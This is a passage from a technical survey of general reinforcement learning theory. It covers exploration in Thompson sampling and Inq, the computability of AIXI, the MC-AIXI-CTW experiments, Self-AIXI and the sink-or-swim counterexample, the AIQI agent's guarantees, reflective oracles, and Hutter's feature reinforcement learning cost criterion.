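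- Such a candidate must therefore agree with the truth about what both policies earn. If its own favourite policy looks at least as good as the truly optimal one, it must be nearly as good in reality.

By the earlier result on recoverable environments, Thompson sampling also has sublinear regret there, under the same conditions on discounting.

The agent is not strongly optimal, because it sometimes continues a test that it should abandon. Suppose action $\beta$ always gives a reward of 0.5. Taking $\alpha$ twice in a row gives no reward at first, but may lead to a better reward from some unknown step $k$ onwards. Even if no such step exists, the agent must test for it infinitely often. After the first $\alpha$ of each test, the best choice is to turn back, but the agent follows its sampled policy and takes a second $\alpha$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its value is then at least 0.045 below the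 optimum. The agent never stops making this mistake, but makes it less and less often, so the expected loss tends to zero.

Thompson sampling can also waste steps on exploration. Leike and colleagues describe a bandit problem in which arm 1 gives a reward of $1-\varepsilon$, one of $n$ other arms gives 1, and the rest give 0. With $n = 100$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the Bayes-optimal agent stays with arm 1 and loses one unit of reward over 100 steps, compared with always pulling the best arm. A Thompson sampler that draws a new environment after every pull tries about half of the arms and loses about 50 units.

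### Inq

Leike and colleagues left open whether any randomised agent could be strongly asymptotically optimal in general environments. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) shows that the Inquisitive Reinforcement Learner (Inq) is. At each step Inq either acts on its current beliefs or explores, and the more it expects to learn from exploring, the more likely it is to explore.

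Inq measures learning by information gain, which is how far its weights move between the start and the end of an experiment (the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two sets of weights). For every length $m$, it considers the $m$-step plan with the highest expected information gain, called an expedition. The probability that it takes the next step of an expedition is proportional to that expected gain. In the two-arm example with $p = 0.05$, pulling arm 2 has an expected gain of

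$$-0.05\ln 0.05 - 0.95\ln 0.95 \approx 0.20.$$

Pulling arm 1 has a gain of zero, and after a single pull of arm 2 there is nothing left to learn.

Inq can drop out of an expedition at any step, unlike a Thompson sampler, which commits itself to finishing what it starts. At each step Inq also considers expeditions that would have begun a few steps ago, so it always has some chance of completing a long one. If it had to finish every expedition, its value would fall sharply each time it began a long one, and this would happen infinitely often.

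Cohen and colleagues' intuition is that Inq, like Mentee, has only a finite amount to learn, so its probability of exploring tends to zero. By then it has accurate beliefs about the effects of all action sequences, including those it rarely takes. Inq is therefore strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable environments, provided that the discounting is geometric or similar. Catt reports that in grid-world experiments Inq outperformed the other asymptotically optimal agents, including Thompson sampling and BayesExp, which explores in separate phases.

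Inq's exploration would also overcome a dogmatic prior. Even if Inq were 99% sure that deviating meant ruin, it would eventually deviate to find out whether the threat was real. If it was, Inq would be ruined. The same kind of exploration leads asymptotically optimal agents into traps.

### What planning costs, and what no program can compute

All these agents have to plan, and directly searching $m$ steps ahead takes time proportional to $(|\mathcal{A}|\,|\mathcal{E}|)^m$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ and $|\mathcal{E}|$ are the numbers of actions and percepts. The agent has to search again at the next step, although it can keep the part of the tree below the action and percept that occurred. Updating the weights also takes a lot of computation, since every percept requires a calculation for every candidate.

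A more basic problem is that no program can compute AIXI's actions, even with unlimited time. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) works out how far from computable they are using the arithmetical hierarchy, which ranks problems by how much help a computer would need to solve them. A program can compute the answer to any problem at level $\Delta^0_1$. If a problem is at level $\Delta^0_2$, also called limit computable, a program can produce guesses that converge to the answer, but it may never be able to tell how close they are. Beyond that level, an ordinary computer can't even approximate the answer in this sense.

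| Agent | Exactly optimal actions | Actions within $\varepsilon$ of optimal |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its computable environment | $\Delta^0_2$ | $\Delta^0_1$ |
| AIXI with a finite lifetime | $\Delta^0_3$, $\Sigma^0_1$-hard | $\Delta^0_2$, $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, recursive value | $\Delta^0_3$, $\Sigma^0_1$-hard | $\Delta^0_2$, $\Sigma^0_1$-hard |
| AIXI with an infinite horizon, iterative value | $\Delta^0_4$, $\Pi^0_2$-hard | $\Delta^0_3$, $\Pi^0_2$-hard |

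The $\Delta$ levels are upper bounds, and the entries marked "hard" are lower bounds. A $\Sigma^0_1$-hard problem is not computable, and a $\Pi^0_2$-hard problem is not even limit computable. The lower bounds for AIXI hold for particular universal machines.

Ties are one source of difficulty. If two actions have exactly the same value, a program that calculates more and more digits will never find a difference, but it can never rule one out either. An agent that accepts any action within $\varepsilon$ of the best avoids this problem.

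The other source is programs that stop printing percepts, which no algorithm can reliably identify. The iterative definition of value counts only futures in which the percepts never stop, while the recursive definition also counts rewards received before the percepts stop. AIXI becomes limit computable if it uses the recursive definition and its actions only have to be within $\varepsilon$ of optimal. Learning adds to the difficulty, since an agent that knows its environment can compute an $\varepsilon$-optimal action outright (first row of the table).

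The probabilities that a hypothesis assigns to the next observation may sum to less than 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) compares two readings of the missing probability. On the first, it is the chance that the agent dies. In their example, action 1 always gives a reward of 1, while action 2 gives a reward of 2 with probability 1/2 and otherwise kills the agent. If the reward at step $t$ has weight $2^{-t}$, always choosing action 1 has value 1 and always choosing action 2 has value only 2/3. On the second reading, the hypothesis makes no prediction about what comes next, and the agent should treat the rest as unknown. Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that the missing probability tends to match a real chance of death. They find that the second reading can be easier to compute when they replace reward with more general goals.

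### MC-AIXI-CTW

In 2011, Veness and colleagues built a working agent along these lines, usually called MC-AIXI-CTW after Monte Carlo search and context tree weighting. They replaced the two parts of AIXI that are impossible to implement, using a mixture of context trees instead of a mixture of all programs, and a random search instead of a complete one.

The agent writes its history as a string of bits and predicts the next percept one bit at a time. Each candidate model is a tree that sorts histories by their most recent bits. One tree might have three leaves, for histories ending in 1, in 10 and in 00. Each leaf stores how many 0s and 1s have followed such histories. If a leaf has seen $a$ zeros and $b$ ones, it predicts a 1 with probability

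$$\frac{b + 1/2}{a + b + 1},$$

so after three 1s and no 0s the prediction is 0.875. All histories that end in the same way share these counts, which is how the agent uses its experience in new histories.

The mixture includes every tree up to a depth of $D$ bits, with more weight on smaller trees. There are 26 trees of depth up to 3 and about 210 billion of depth up to 6. Context tree weighting averages over all of them without listing them. At each node $n$ of one full tree, it combines the possibility that the node is a leaf with the possibility that it splits:

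$$P^n_w = \tfrac{1}{2}P^n_{\text{leaf}} + \tfrac{1}{2}P^{n0}_w P^{n1}_w.$$

A new bit affects only the nodes on one path from the root, so at depth 6 the update involves seven nodes.

To choose an action, the agent uses the model to simulate possible futures. It builds a search tree, tries promising actions more often, and selects actions at random once a simulation leaves the tree. As the number of simulations grows, the estimated values converge to those of a complete search. In the experiments, the agent looked only 2 to 12 steps ahead, which is too few for the Bayesian plan to include much exploration, so Veness and colleagues made it sometimes act at random while it was learning.

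They tested it on small problems, most of which hide part of the state. In Tiger, for example, the agent must listen to find out which of two doors hides a tiger, and listening gives the right answer 85% of the time. In Extended Tiger, it can listen usefully only while sitting and must stand up before opening a door. The table gives the amount of experience each model had, the number of complete past steps that fit within the tree's depth, and the average reward per step afterwards, with exploration turned off.

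| Problem | Steps of experience | Past steps within the tree depth | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-dimensional maze | 5,000 | 10 | 0.50 |
| Cheese maze | 2,500 | 8 | 1.28 |
| Tiger | 25,000 | 8 | 1.12 |
| Extended Tiger | 50,000 | 7 | 3.97 |
| 4-by-4 grid | 25,000 | 24 | 0.24 |
| Tic-tac-toe | 500,000 | 2 | 0.60 |
| Biased rock-paper-scissors | 10,000 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Kuhn poker | 5,000,000 | 5 | 0.06 |

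Veness and colleagues describe these results as optimal or nearly so. In Kuhn poker, a three-card game, the best possible average is 1/18, or about 0.056. The agent did at least as well as two earlier algorithms, U-Tree and Active-LZ, on every problem where the researchers could compare them.

They also replaced the tree search with a simpler method that averages the results of random simulations after each possible first action. The scores hardly changed, except in Extended Tiger, where the average fell from 3.97 to −0.97. Most of the problems therefore tested the model more than the planning.

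A harder test was a version of Pac-Man with about $10^{60}$ underlying states, in which the agent could see only its immediate surroundings. After 250,000 steps it avoided walls, looked for food and ran from ghosts, but it had not learned to chase the ghosts after eating a power pill.

The guarantees for this agent require that the next percept depend only on a fixed number of recent steps, by rules that don't change, and that the trees be deep enough to cover those steps. If each step takes 4 bits, a tree of depth 96 covers 24 steps. If the corridor with a sign at the start and two doors at the end is 30 steps long, the sign is more than 24 steps back when the agent reaches the doors. The model then gives both doors the same chance of a reward, and the agent chooses correctly half the time however long it trains. The agent would also fail to predict the 1 at step 10,000 in the string of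 perfect squares, because the 24 steps before it look the same as the 24 steps before the 0 at step 9,999.

A deeper tree solves the corridor if every step looks the same. But if the walls show a random bit at each step, the tree needs separate counts for each pattern of bits between the sign and the doors. Over 30 steps there are about a billion patterns, and the agent would hardly ever see the same one twice. Veness and colleagues acknowledged that a large tree can require prohibitive amounts of experience, and thought it unrealistic to expect their agent to cope with real images or sound. They suggested letting the trees split on other tests of the history. A tree that could test which sign appeared last would need only one split for a corridor of any length, but someone would have to supply that test.

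### After MC-AIXI-CTW

Fifteen years later, *From AGI to ASI* still calls practical algorithms that scale "elusive" and says that the theory of AIXI has not been the main driver of modern AI. Much of the later work concerns the predictor. A large neural network that learns to predict sequences from many environments can approximate a Bayesian mixture without storing each candidate model separately, and in principle such training could approach the universal mixture. An agent could then run an explicit search using the network's predictions. Other researchers have moved most of the planning into the predictor too, by having the agent predict its own actions.

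Some work deals with environments that contain other agents. AIXI's hypotheses are all computable but AIXI is not, so none of them can represent an environment that contains a second AIXI. Leike constructs a larger class that includes environments containing agents that reason about the class itself, and that is still limit computable. When Thompson samplers that use this class interact in an unknown computable environment, eventually none of them could gain more than a small amount by changing its policy alone.

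## Learning values or one's own behaviour without planning

An agent that plans afresh at every step discards most of what it has computed. Most practical reinforcement learning agents waste less, because they learn values or a policy directly from rewards and reuse them. But no history recurs in general reinforcement learning, so this reuse needs some other justification.

### Repeating whole policies

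The simplest approach is to try a policy many times and keep it if it does well. This works if the environment regularly restarts. *Optimal Direct Policy Search* (Glasmachers and Schmidhuber, 2011) assumes a POMDP with finitely many states in which every policy eventually reaches an end state and a new episode begins. The number of steps in an episode has bounded mean and variance. A policy may use everything that has happened in the current episode, but that history is cleared before the next one, so the agent can run the same policy repeatedly and average its scores.

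Their algorithm works through a list of all programs that turn a history into a distribution over actions. In epoch $n$ it tests the first $N_n$ programs for $E_n$ episodes each, then follows the best one for $X_n$ episodes. Each program gets a limited time to choose an action, so a program that never halts can't hold up the search. The time limit and the other three numbers all grow without bound, subject to two conditions:

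$$\frac{N_n}{E_n} \to 0, \qquad \frac{N_n E_n}{X_n} \to 0.$$

The condition on the left makes it increasingly unlikely that a bad policy gets the highest average score by luck. If the variance of a single episode's score is at most $\sigma^2$, the chance that any of the $N_n$ averages is wrong by $\varepsilon/4$ or more is at most $16\sigma^2 N_n/(\varepsilon^2 E_n)$, which tends to zero. The other condition makes the share of episodes spent on testing tend to zero. Glasmachers and Schmidhuber prove that the agent's average score then converges to the best that any computable policy can achieve. Because the agent never models the environment, the environment's probabilities don't have to be computable.

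They tried this on a grid of 48 cells plus an end state. The agent sees only a 0 or a 1 in each cell, the action that leads towards the end state depends on the row, and 30% of actions have the opposite effect. The best policy is still simple and depends only on the last three observations. It was 128th on their list, and they tested $10n$ policies in epoch $n$, so it entered the search in epoch 13. In the early epochs the agent often chose policies that had been lucky in a few trials, but its performance was stable after about epoch 20.

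Without resets, an agent cannot fairly compare policies by trying them one after another. If it follows one policy for 1,000 steps and another for the next 1,000, the second starts from whatever situation the first left behind, so its low score may result from the first policy's mistakes.

### Predicting one's own actions

In *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, Catt, Grau-Moya and colleagues (2023) propose Self-AIXI, an agent that needs no resets. They started from programs such as AlphaZero and MuZero, which search for good moves and train a neural network to predict the moves the search will choose. The network then guides later searches. Self-AIXI relies on prediction alone, without search.

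Like AIXI, Self-AIXI predicts percepts with a mixture environment $\xi$. It also predicts its own actions, with a mixture $\zeta$ of candidate policies:

$$\zeta(a \mid h) = \sum_{\pi} \omega(\pi \mid h)\, \pi(a \mid h).$$

When the agent takes action $a$ after history $h$, Bayes' rule multiplies the weight of each candidate $\pi$ by $\pi(a \mid h)/\zeta(a \mid h)$. The agent chooses the action

$$\pi_S(h) = \arg\max_a Q^\zeta_\xi(h, a),$$

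which is the best action now if the agent will afterwards behave as $\zeta$ predicts.

Suppose action 1 has an estimated value of 0.8 and action 2 has 0.3, and $\zeta$ gives action 1 probability 0.6. If the agent behaved as predicted, its expected value would be $0.6 \times 0.8 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.6$. It takes action 1 instead and expects 0.8. The weight of a candidate policy that gave action 1 probability 1 then grows by a factor of $1/0.6 \approx 1.67$. Each candidate covers many histories, so the agent now predicts that it will also choose better in other situations where this candidate would act well. This raises the estimated values of actions that lead to those situations. Improvements therefore spread from later choices to earlier ones, much as they do in Q-learning.

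Catt and colleagues tested self-prediction by modifying MC-AIXI-CTW, which picks its own actions at random once a simulation leaves its search tree. The modified version predicts those actions with a second context-tree model. By the end of 10,000 steps, its average reward was 1.08 in the cheese maze, compared with −1.0 for the original, 0.5 compared with −0.29 in Tiger, and 0.24 compared with 0 in the 4-by-4 grid. The two versions differed little in two easier games. These figures come from single runs. Both versions still used a tree search, so the experiment is evidence that self-prediction can improve planning, but not that it can replace planning.

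Catt and colleagues prove that the expected value of the theoretical agent, Self-AIXI, approaches AIXI's under two assumptions. Self-AIXI's own policy must be among the candidates in $\zeta$, and it must be "sensible off-policy", which means roughly that the agent would do nearly as well after actions it doesn't take as after those it does. Formally, let the shortfall be the optimal value minus the value of the predicted behaviour. The expected shortfall after the worst possible next action must be at most $1+\alpha$ times the expected shortfall after the action taken, for some $1+\alpha$ below $1/\gamma$ (about 1.11 when $\gamma = 0.9$). They conjecture that this holds except in some exotic cases.

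### Sink or swim

Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, objects that the off-policy assumption ("reasonable off-policy" in the post) essentially assumes the conclusion. Wyeth credits a writer known as Diffractor with a simple example of how the assumption can fail. An agent that swims very well wants to get from one island to another, but once in the water it could also choose to sink and drown.

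Staying on the island gives a reward of 0.5 per step. Jumping in gives 0 for one step. After that, swimming gives 1 per step and sinking gives 0 forever. With $\gamma = 0.9$, jumping in and swimming has a value of 0.9, so AIXI would do it if it knew these rewards.

Suppose Self-AIXI also knows them, but predicts that once in the water it would swim with probability only 0.4. It then values jumping at $0.9 \times 0.4 = 0.36$ and stays where it is. It would in fact certainly swim there, because it values swimming at 1 and sinking at 0. But it never enters the water, so it gets no evidence about what it would do there, and its prediction stays at 0.4.

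The off-policy assumption fails here. After staying, the predicted behaviour is worth 0.5, which is 0.4 below the optimum of 0.9. After jumping, it is worth 0.4, which is 0.6 below the optimum of 1. The ratio of the second shortfall to the first is 1.5, above the limit of 1.11.

In this example, Self-AIXI knows everything about its environment and is wrong only about itself, unlike an AIXI that never tries an unknown arm. It could avoid the mistake by planning both steps together, but planning also has a drawback, because a planner assumes it will carry out its plan. Wyeth describes a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site where radiation in some rooms flips bits in its memory and makes it misbehave. AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly. An agent that predicts its own actions can learn that it misbehaves there and stay out.

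Wyeth tried to replace the assumption with a clearer one, proposing a theorem that in a deterministic environment, an agent is nearly optimal if it is sufficiently confident about both the environment and its own policy. An edit to the post marks the theorem as broken because the proof overlooked that the agent may underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. According to *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025), nobody had shown that the original assumption holds for any combination of policies and environments.

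### Predicting returns

Kim and Lee drop the model of the environment as well. Their agent, Universal AI with Q-Induction (AIQI), predicts only the return that would follow each available action, and usually takes the action with the highest predicted return. AIXI, Inq and the other agents with comparable guarantees learn to predict percepts, and it had been an open problem whether an agent could have such guarantees without predicting percepts.

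The agent can't observe a full return, which includes rewards from the endless future. AIQI therefore counts only the next $H$ rewards and rounds the result down to a multiple of $1/M$:

$$R_{t,H} = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{H-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}, \qquad z_t = \frac{\lfloor M R_{t,H} \rfloor}{M}.$$

With $M = 1{,}000$, for example, a return of 0.73482 becomes 0.734.

The agent can't write each return into its history next to the action that led to it in time to predict the next one, because a return depends on rewards the agent hasn't yet received. With $H = 66$, the return from step 999 depends on rewards up to step 1,064, so the agent doesn't know it when choosing its action at step 1,000. The last 65 returns are all incomplete at that point.

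AIQI avoids this by writing in a return only once every $N$ steps, where $N$ is at least $H$. With $N = 104$, the copy of the history it uses at step 1,000 contains the returns from steps 64, 168, 272 and so on up to 896. The last of these depends on rewards up to step 961, so it is complete by step 1,000. At step 1,001 the agent uses another copy, with returns from steps 65, 169 and so on up to 897. It rotates through 104 such copies, each with its own predictor. Every copy contains all the actions and percepts.

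Each predictor is a mixture of candidate rules. A rule $\phi$ gives a probability for each possible return after any history and action. The predictor updates the weight of $\phi$ using Bayes' rule whenever a return is complete.

Suppose the agent has to match a hidden string that repeats every three bits. One rule might predict a return of 0.999 if the action equals the bit from three steps ago and 0.899 if it doesn't, since a single mistake lowers the return by 0.1 when $\gamma = 0.9$. The first value is slightly below 1 because the return covers only 66 steps. This rule applies after every history long enough to contain that bit, so evidence gathered at one step affects the agent's choices at all later ones.

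If $\psi$ is the mixture for the current step, the agent estimates the value of action $a$ as

$$\hat{Q}(h, a) = \sum_z z\, \psi(z \mid h a).$$

With probability $1-\tau$ it takes the action with the highest estimate, and otherwise it picks an action at random. Every action therefore always has probability at least $\tau/|\mathcal{A}|$, where $|\mathcal{A}|$ is the number of actions.

### What Kim and Lee prove

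They prove that, for any tolerance $\varepsilon$, AIQI's parameters can be chosen so that, with probability 1, the gap between the agent's value and the optimal value eventually stays at or below $\varepsilon$. The last column of the table gives the parameters for $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 0.9$.

| Parameter | Meaning | Requirement | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\tau$ | Probability of choosing at random | $\tau \le \varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | At most 0.001 |
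| $M$ | Number of possible rounded returns | $M \ge 10/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma))$ | At least 1,000 |
| $H$ | Number of rewards in a return | Effective horizon for a tolerance of at most $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)/10$ | 66, for a tolerance of 0.001 |
| $N$ | Steps between returns in a record | $N \ge H + \log_\gamma(\varepsilon/5)$ | At least 104 |

We get the last requirement by adding $\ln 0.02/\ln 0.9 \approx 37.1$ to 66 and rounding up. The theorem also assumes that each mixture contains the correct rule for predicting the agent's own returns. This assumption, called the grain of truth, is hard to satisfy.

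The guarantee extends to other ways of discounting if the weights eventually shrink by at least a constant factor per step. It doesn't cover weights such as $1/(t(t+1))$, which make the effective horizon grow without limit, because AIQI uses the same $H$ throughout. Kim and Lee also show that if several AIQI agents share an environment, and each has a grain of truth about the environment the others create for it, then eventually none could gain more than $\varepsilon$ by changing its policy alone.

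### How the proof works

Kim and Lee divide the argument into four steps:

1. The predicted distribution of returns converges to the true one.
2. The estimated values of actions therefore become nearly correct, apart from small errors due to rounding and to ignoring rewards after $H$ steps.
3. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate on all but a fraction $\tau$ of steps, so its choices are nearly the best available if it will behave as usual afterwards.
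4. An agent whose choices are nearly best in this sense after all the histories that matter is nearly optimal overall.

Sink or swim shows why the first step is difficult. An agent can predict the results of staying on the island perfectly and still be wrong about jumping. David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that a mixture containing the truth eventually predicts the whole future correctly, but their theorem covers only futures that the agent's own behaviour makes possible. Random exploration makes every sequence of actions possible. Each sequence of $k$ actions always has probability at least $(\tau/|\mathcal{A}|)^k$, so if the overall prediction error becomes small enough, the error after that sequence must be small too.

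$N$ is larger than $H$ for the same reason. To show that AIQI would act well at step 1,030 after some hypothetical actions from step 1,000 onwards, the proof needs a record in which every return is complete. With $N = 104$, the record for step 1,030 has its last return at step 926, which is complete by step 991. If $N$ were 66, the last return would be at step 964 and would depend on rewards up to step 1,029, and therefore on the hypothetical actions.

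For the fourth step, let $g(h)$ be the gap between the best action-value after $h$ under the agent's own policy and the value of that policy. Kim and Lee show that

$$V^*(h) - V^\pi(h) \le g(h) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(h') - V^\pi(h')\big],$$

where $h'$ is the history one step later if the agent takes the action whose value its policy underuses most. The same inequality applies to $h'$, so we can repeat it. After $L = N - H + 1$ repetitions, the part not yet accounted for is at most $\gamma^L$, and the rest is a discounted sum of one-step gaps.

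In our example, $L = 39$ and $0.9^{39} \approx 0.016$, which is below the proof's limit of 0.02 for this part. Rounding, ignored rewards, random actions and prediction errors each contribute at most 0.02, and the total is at most 0.1.

This could take an enormous amount of time. With two actions and these parameters, the proof applies only once every event's predicted probability is within about $5 \times 10^{-130}$ of the true one, because 39 exploratory actions in a row are so unlikely. The agent may do well much sooner, but Kim and Lee give no bound on how long it takes. Because AIQI never stops exploring, it will eventually try a trap that is always one action away, but an agent can do this and still be asymptotically optimal.

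Kim and Lee use the same proof to show that Self-AIXI is also asymptotically within $\varepsilon$ of optimal if it takes a random action with probability $\tau$, where $\varepsilon$ depends on $\tau$. This version no longer has to be sensible off-policy, but it still has to include its own policy among its candidates and the true environment among its models. On the island, with $\tau = 0.001$ and two actions, it jumps about once every 2,000 steps and then almost certainly swims.

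### A test with context trees

Kim and Lee also implemented AIQI, using context trees to predict returns. They compared it with MC-AIXI-CTW on biased rock-paper-scissors, Kuhn poker and the 4-by-4 grid, with eight runs of each. For the same computing time, AIQI did better in all three.

AIQI's advantage is that it chooses actions quickly. It ran for 100,000 steps, while the planner, MC-AIXI-CTW, which has to simulate possible futures before every action, ran for 10,000. To save time, Kim and Lee also limited the planner to 40 simulations per action in the grid. They note that it can reach optimal performance with orders of magnitude more computation. The experiment therefore favours AIQI when computation is scarce, but it doesn't show that AIQI needs less experience.

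The theorem doesn't cover these runs. Kim and Lee set $N$ equal to $H$, but the argument about hypothetical actions needs a gap between the two. They also used only 9 or 13 possible returns.

### Learning from someone else's behaviour

AIQI learns what returns follow when the behaviour that produced its history continues. It needs to know these returns if the behaviour is its own, but they can badly mislead it if another policy was in control.

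In the smallest version of Kim and Lee's counterexample, an episode has two steps, and only the second gives a reward. Choosing action 1 twice earns 1, choosing action 1 and then action 2 earns nothing, and starting with action 2 earns 0.2, whatever comes next. The policy in control starts with action 1 half the time, but then chooses it again only 10% of the time.

After watching this for long enough, AIQI correctly predicts an average final reward of 0.1 after starting with action 1 and 0.2 after starting with action 2. If it took over, it would start with action 2. With $\gamma = 0.5$, and ignoring exploration, continuing like this has a value of 0.067 at the start of an episode, compared with 0.333 for always choosing action 1.

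An agent with a model of the environment would avoid this mistake. The other policy chooses action 1 twice in about 5% of episodes, so AIXI would learn that this earns 1 and plan to do it every time. AIQI isn't self-optimizing. Kim and Lee prove that for every $H \ge 2$, given small enough $\varepsilon$ and large enough $M$, there is some environment, behaviour and discount factor for which a self-optimizing policy exists but AIQI stays more than $\varepsilon$ below the optimum. Hutter's 2002 theorem guarantees that AIXI succeeds in such cases.

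On the histories the agents themselves generate, however, AIQI has the advantage, because it keeps exploring until its predictions are right, while AIXI may never try an action that would have been better.

Some model-free methods avoid AIQI's mistake. Q-learning, for example, updates each entry with the highest value available at the next step, even if the policy in control takes a different action. If the state includes the first action of the episode, Q-learning would learn from the same data that starting with action 1 is better. Nobody has yet proved a guarantee like AIQI's for an agent that updates its values this way, and Kim and Lee list such a proof as future work.

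### How an agent can contain the truth about itself

The rule for the three-bit string predicted a return of 0.999 after a correct action, which is right only if the agent also matches the later bits. If it guessed them at random, the return after a correct action would be about 0.55. So the correct rule depends on the agent's future actions, which depend on its predictions, which depend on the rules in its mixture. The grain-of-truth condition requires the mixture to contain the rule that is correct for an agent using that mixture.

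Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer raised the same problem for games in 1993. They showed that players of a repeated game end up close to an equilibrium if each gives some probability to the others' actual strategies and responds optimally to their own beliefs. But a player's optimal response may not be among the strategies that the others consider possible.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) gives an example from the repeated prisoner's dilemma, in which each player chooses at every step whether to cooperate or defect. Suppose both players consider only strategies that cooperate until some fixed step or until the other player defects, and then always defect. The best response to any beliefs about these strategies is another strategy of the same kind, so the set contains a grain of truth. If we add tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's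 last move, the best response may fall outside the set. The set of all computable strategies has the same problem, because the optimal response to a mixture of them is generally not computable.

Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein solve the problem with a reflective oracle, which programs can query about each other and themselves. A program can query whether a given program, on a given input, outputs 1 with probability greater than $p$. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above $p$ and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly $p$, or if the program sometimes fails to halt and this leaves the answer undetermined, the oracle may answer at random.

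The random answers prevent a paradox. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, and then do the opposite of the answer. If the oracle always answered yes, the program would always output 0, so the answer would be wrong. Always answering no would be wrong for the same reason. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly 1/2, and either answer is allowed.

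A program can find a probability to any desired precision by querying the oracle with different values of $p$. Ten queries narrow it down to an interval of width 1/1,024. But the program can't always tell whether two probabilities are exactly equal, so an agent that uses the oracle has to break ties at random.

Kim and Lee use this to give AIQI a grain of truth. They include in the mixtures every return-predicting rule that a program with access to the oracle can calculate to any precision, and they assume that the environment's probabilities can be calculated the same way. AIQI's own policy can then be calculated with the oracle too, so the mixtures contain the correct rule for predicting its returns. Wyeth and colleagues do the same for Self-AIXI and show that its policy can belong to its own set of candidates, which Catt and colleagues had assumed without giving an example.

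No program can replace a reflective oracle, but Leike and colleagues prove that some are limit computable, so a program can approach their answers in the limit. AIQI with context trees is an ordinary program, but the correct rule for its returns may not be among its trees. Wyeth and colleagues doubt that separate players in a game would share an oracle, but find it more reasonable for a single agent to use the same oracle for its beliefs about itself and its environment.

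### What the agent reuses

AIQI shows that an agent can learn values directly even if it never sees the same history twice. It reuses rules that connect histories to returns, rather than an action stored for each history, and it relies on having a correct rule among its candidates from the start.

This requirement is strong. When guessing a hidden string of coin tosses, AIQI could learn that every action succeeds half the time, but it would still match only half the bits, like any other learner.

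A "model-free" agent may still model its environment. AIQI never predicts a percept, but a rule can predict returns by simulating the environment and the agent's later choices. *General agents contain world models* (2025) proves that any agent with bounded regret on a sufficiently diverse set of simple goals must have learned an accurate predictive model of its environment, which its policy encodes. AIQI pursues a single reward, so that result doesn't directly apply to it. Its rules can ignore anything that doesn't affect that reward, while an agent with many different goals in the same environment could ignore much less.

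## Grouping histories that call for the same behaviour

An agent that pursues a single reward can ignore many differences between histories. If it treats all histories that call for the same behaviour as one situation, it can apply what it learns after one of them to the others. An abstraction groups histories in this way with a map $\phi$ that assigns each history $h$ to a state $s = \phi(h)$. The agent can then reach the same state more than once, even though its history never repeats.

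Take again the corridor with a sign at the start and two doors at the end, of which only the one named on the sign leads to a reward. Suppose now that in a red corridor that door pays 0.9 at once, and in a blue corridor it pays 1, but one step later. There are no other rewards, and $\gamma = 0.9$. The main papers on abstraction don't multiply returns by $1-\gamma$, so a reward of 1 now adds 1 to the value, and values can be as high as $1/(1-\gamma) = 10$. On that scale, three possible histories compare as follows when the agent reaches the doors:

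| History | Value of left door | Value of right door | Next reward after choosing left |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Left" sign, red corridor, 3 steps | 0.9 | 0 | 0.9 |
| "Left" sign, blue corridor, 500 steps | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| "Right" sign, red corridor, 3 steps | 0 | 0.9 | 0 |

The two histories with a "left" sign can share a state because each door has the same value after both, even though the histories have little else in common and different rewards follow them. The history with the "right" sign differs from the short "left" history by a single word, but these two can't share a state because an agent that made the same choice after both would lose the whole reward after one of them.

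The two "left" histories should share a state if the agent only needs to choose a door, but not if it needs to predict its next reward, because that requires knowing the colour of the corridor. Hutter has proposed one method of grouping histories for each purpose.

### Maps that predict rewards

In 2009, Hutter proposed feature reinforcement learning, in which the agent searches for a map that turns its history into a small MDP. In some problems a suitable map is obvious. The current board is enough for chess against an opponent whose strategy never changes, and the last two positions of a moving object are enough to predict its path. But the designer of a robot with a camera can't know in advance which features of the image will matter. Hutter therefore wanted a way to compare maps using only the agent's history.

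His criterion is a number of bits:

$$\text{Cost}(\phi \mid h) = \text{CL}(\text{states} \mid \text{actions}) + \text{CL}(\text{rewards} \mid \text{states, actions}) + \text{CL}(\phi).$$

CL stands for code length. The cost is the number of bits it takes to record the sequence of states, then the rewards, and finally the map itself. The code treats the states as an MDP, so it is short when the current state and action predict what comes next. To record $n$ symbols with $m$ possible values, it needs about

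$$nH + \tfrac{m-1}{2}\log_2 n$$

bits, where $H$ is the entropy of the observed frequencies and the other term is the cost of recording those frequencies. The code does this separately for each state and action.

The cost function has to include the prediction of both states and rewards. If it included only rewards, the agent could lower it by adding more and more states. If it included only states, the best map would send every history to a single state, which requires no bits but doesn't help predict rewards.

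Hutter illustrates this with an environment in which the agent has only one action and each observation is a fair coin toss, 0 or 1. The reward is twice the previous observation plus the current one, so it ranges from 0 to 3. The candidate maps keep the last few observations. Leaving out the cost of the map and small constants, his formulas give these costs for 1,000 steps:

| Observations kept | States | Bits for states | Bits for rewards | Total |
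|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 2,015 | 2,015 |
| 1 | 2 | 1,009 | 1,027 | 2,036 |
| 2 | 4 | 1,048 | 48 | 1,096 |
| 3 | 8 | 1,195 | 84 | 1,279 |

The map that keeps two observations is best because two observations determine the reward completely. Keeping three only adds probabilities to record. Keeping one takes about one bit less per step to encode the rewards but one bit more per step to encode the states, so it is no better than keeping none.

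To find a good map, the agent repeatedly splits a state in two or merges two states. It keeps the change if the cost falls, and occasionally if the cost rises, so that the search doesn't get stuck in a local minimum. To encourage exploration, *Feature Reinforcement Learning* adds an imaginary state with a very high reward and counts each action in each state as having led there once. An action the agent has tried $n$ times then has an estimated probability of about $1/n$ of leading there, which makes rarely tried actions attractive.

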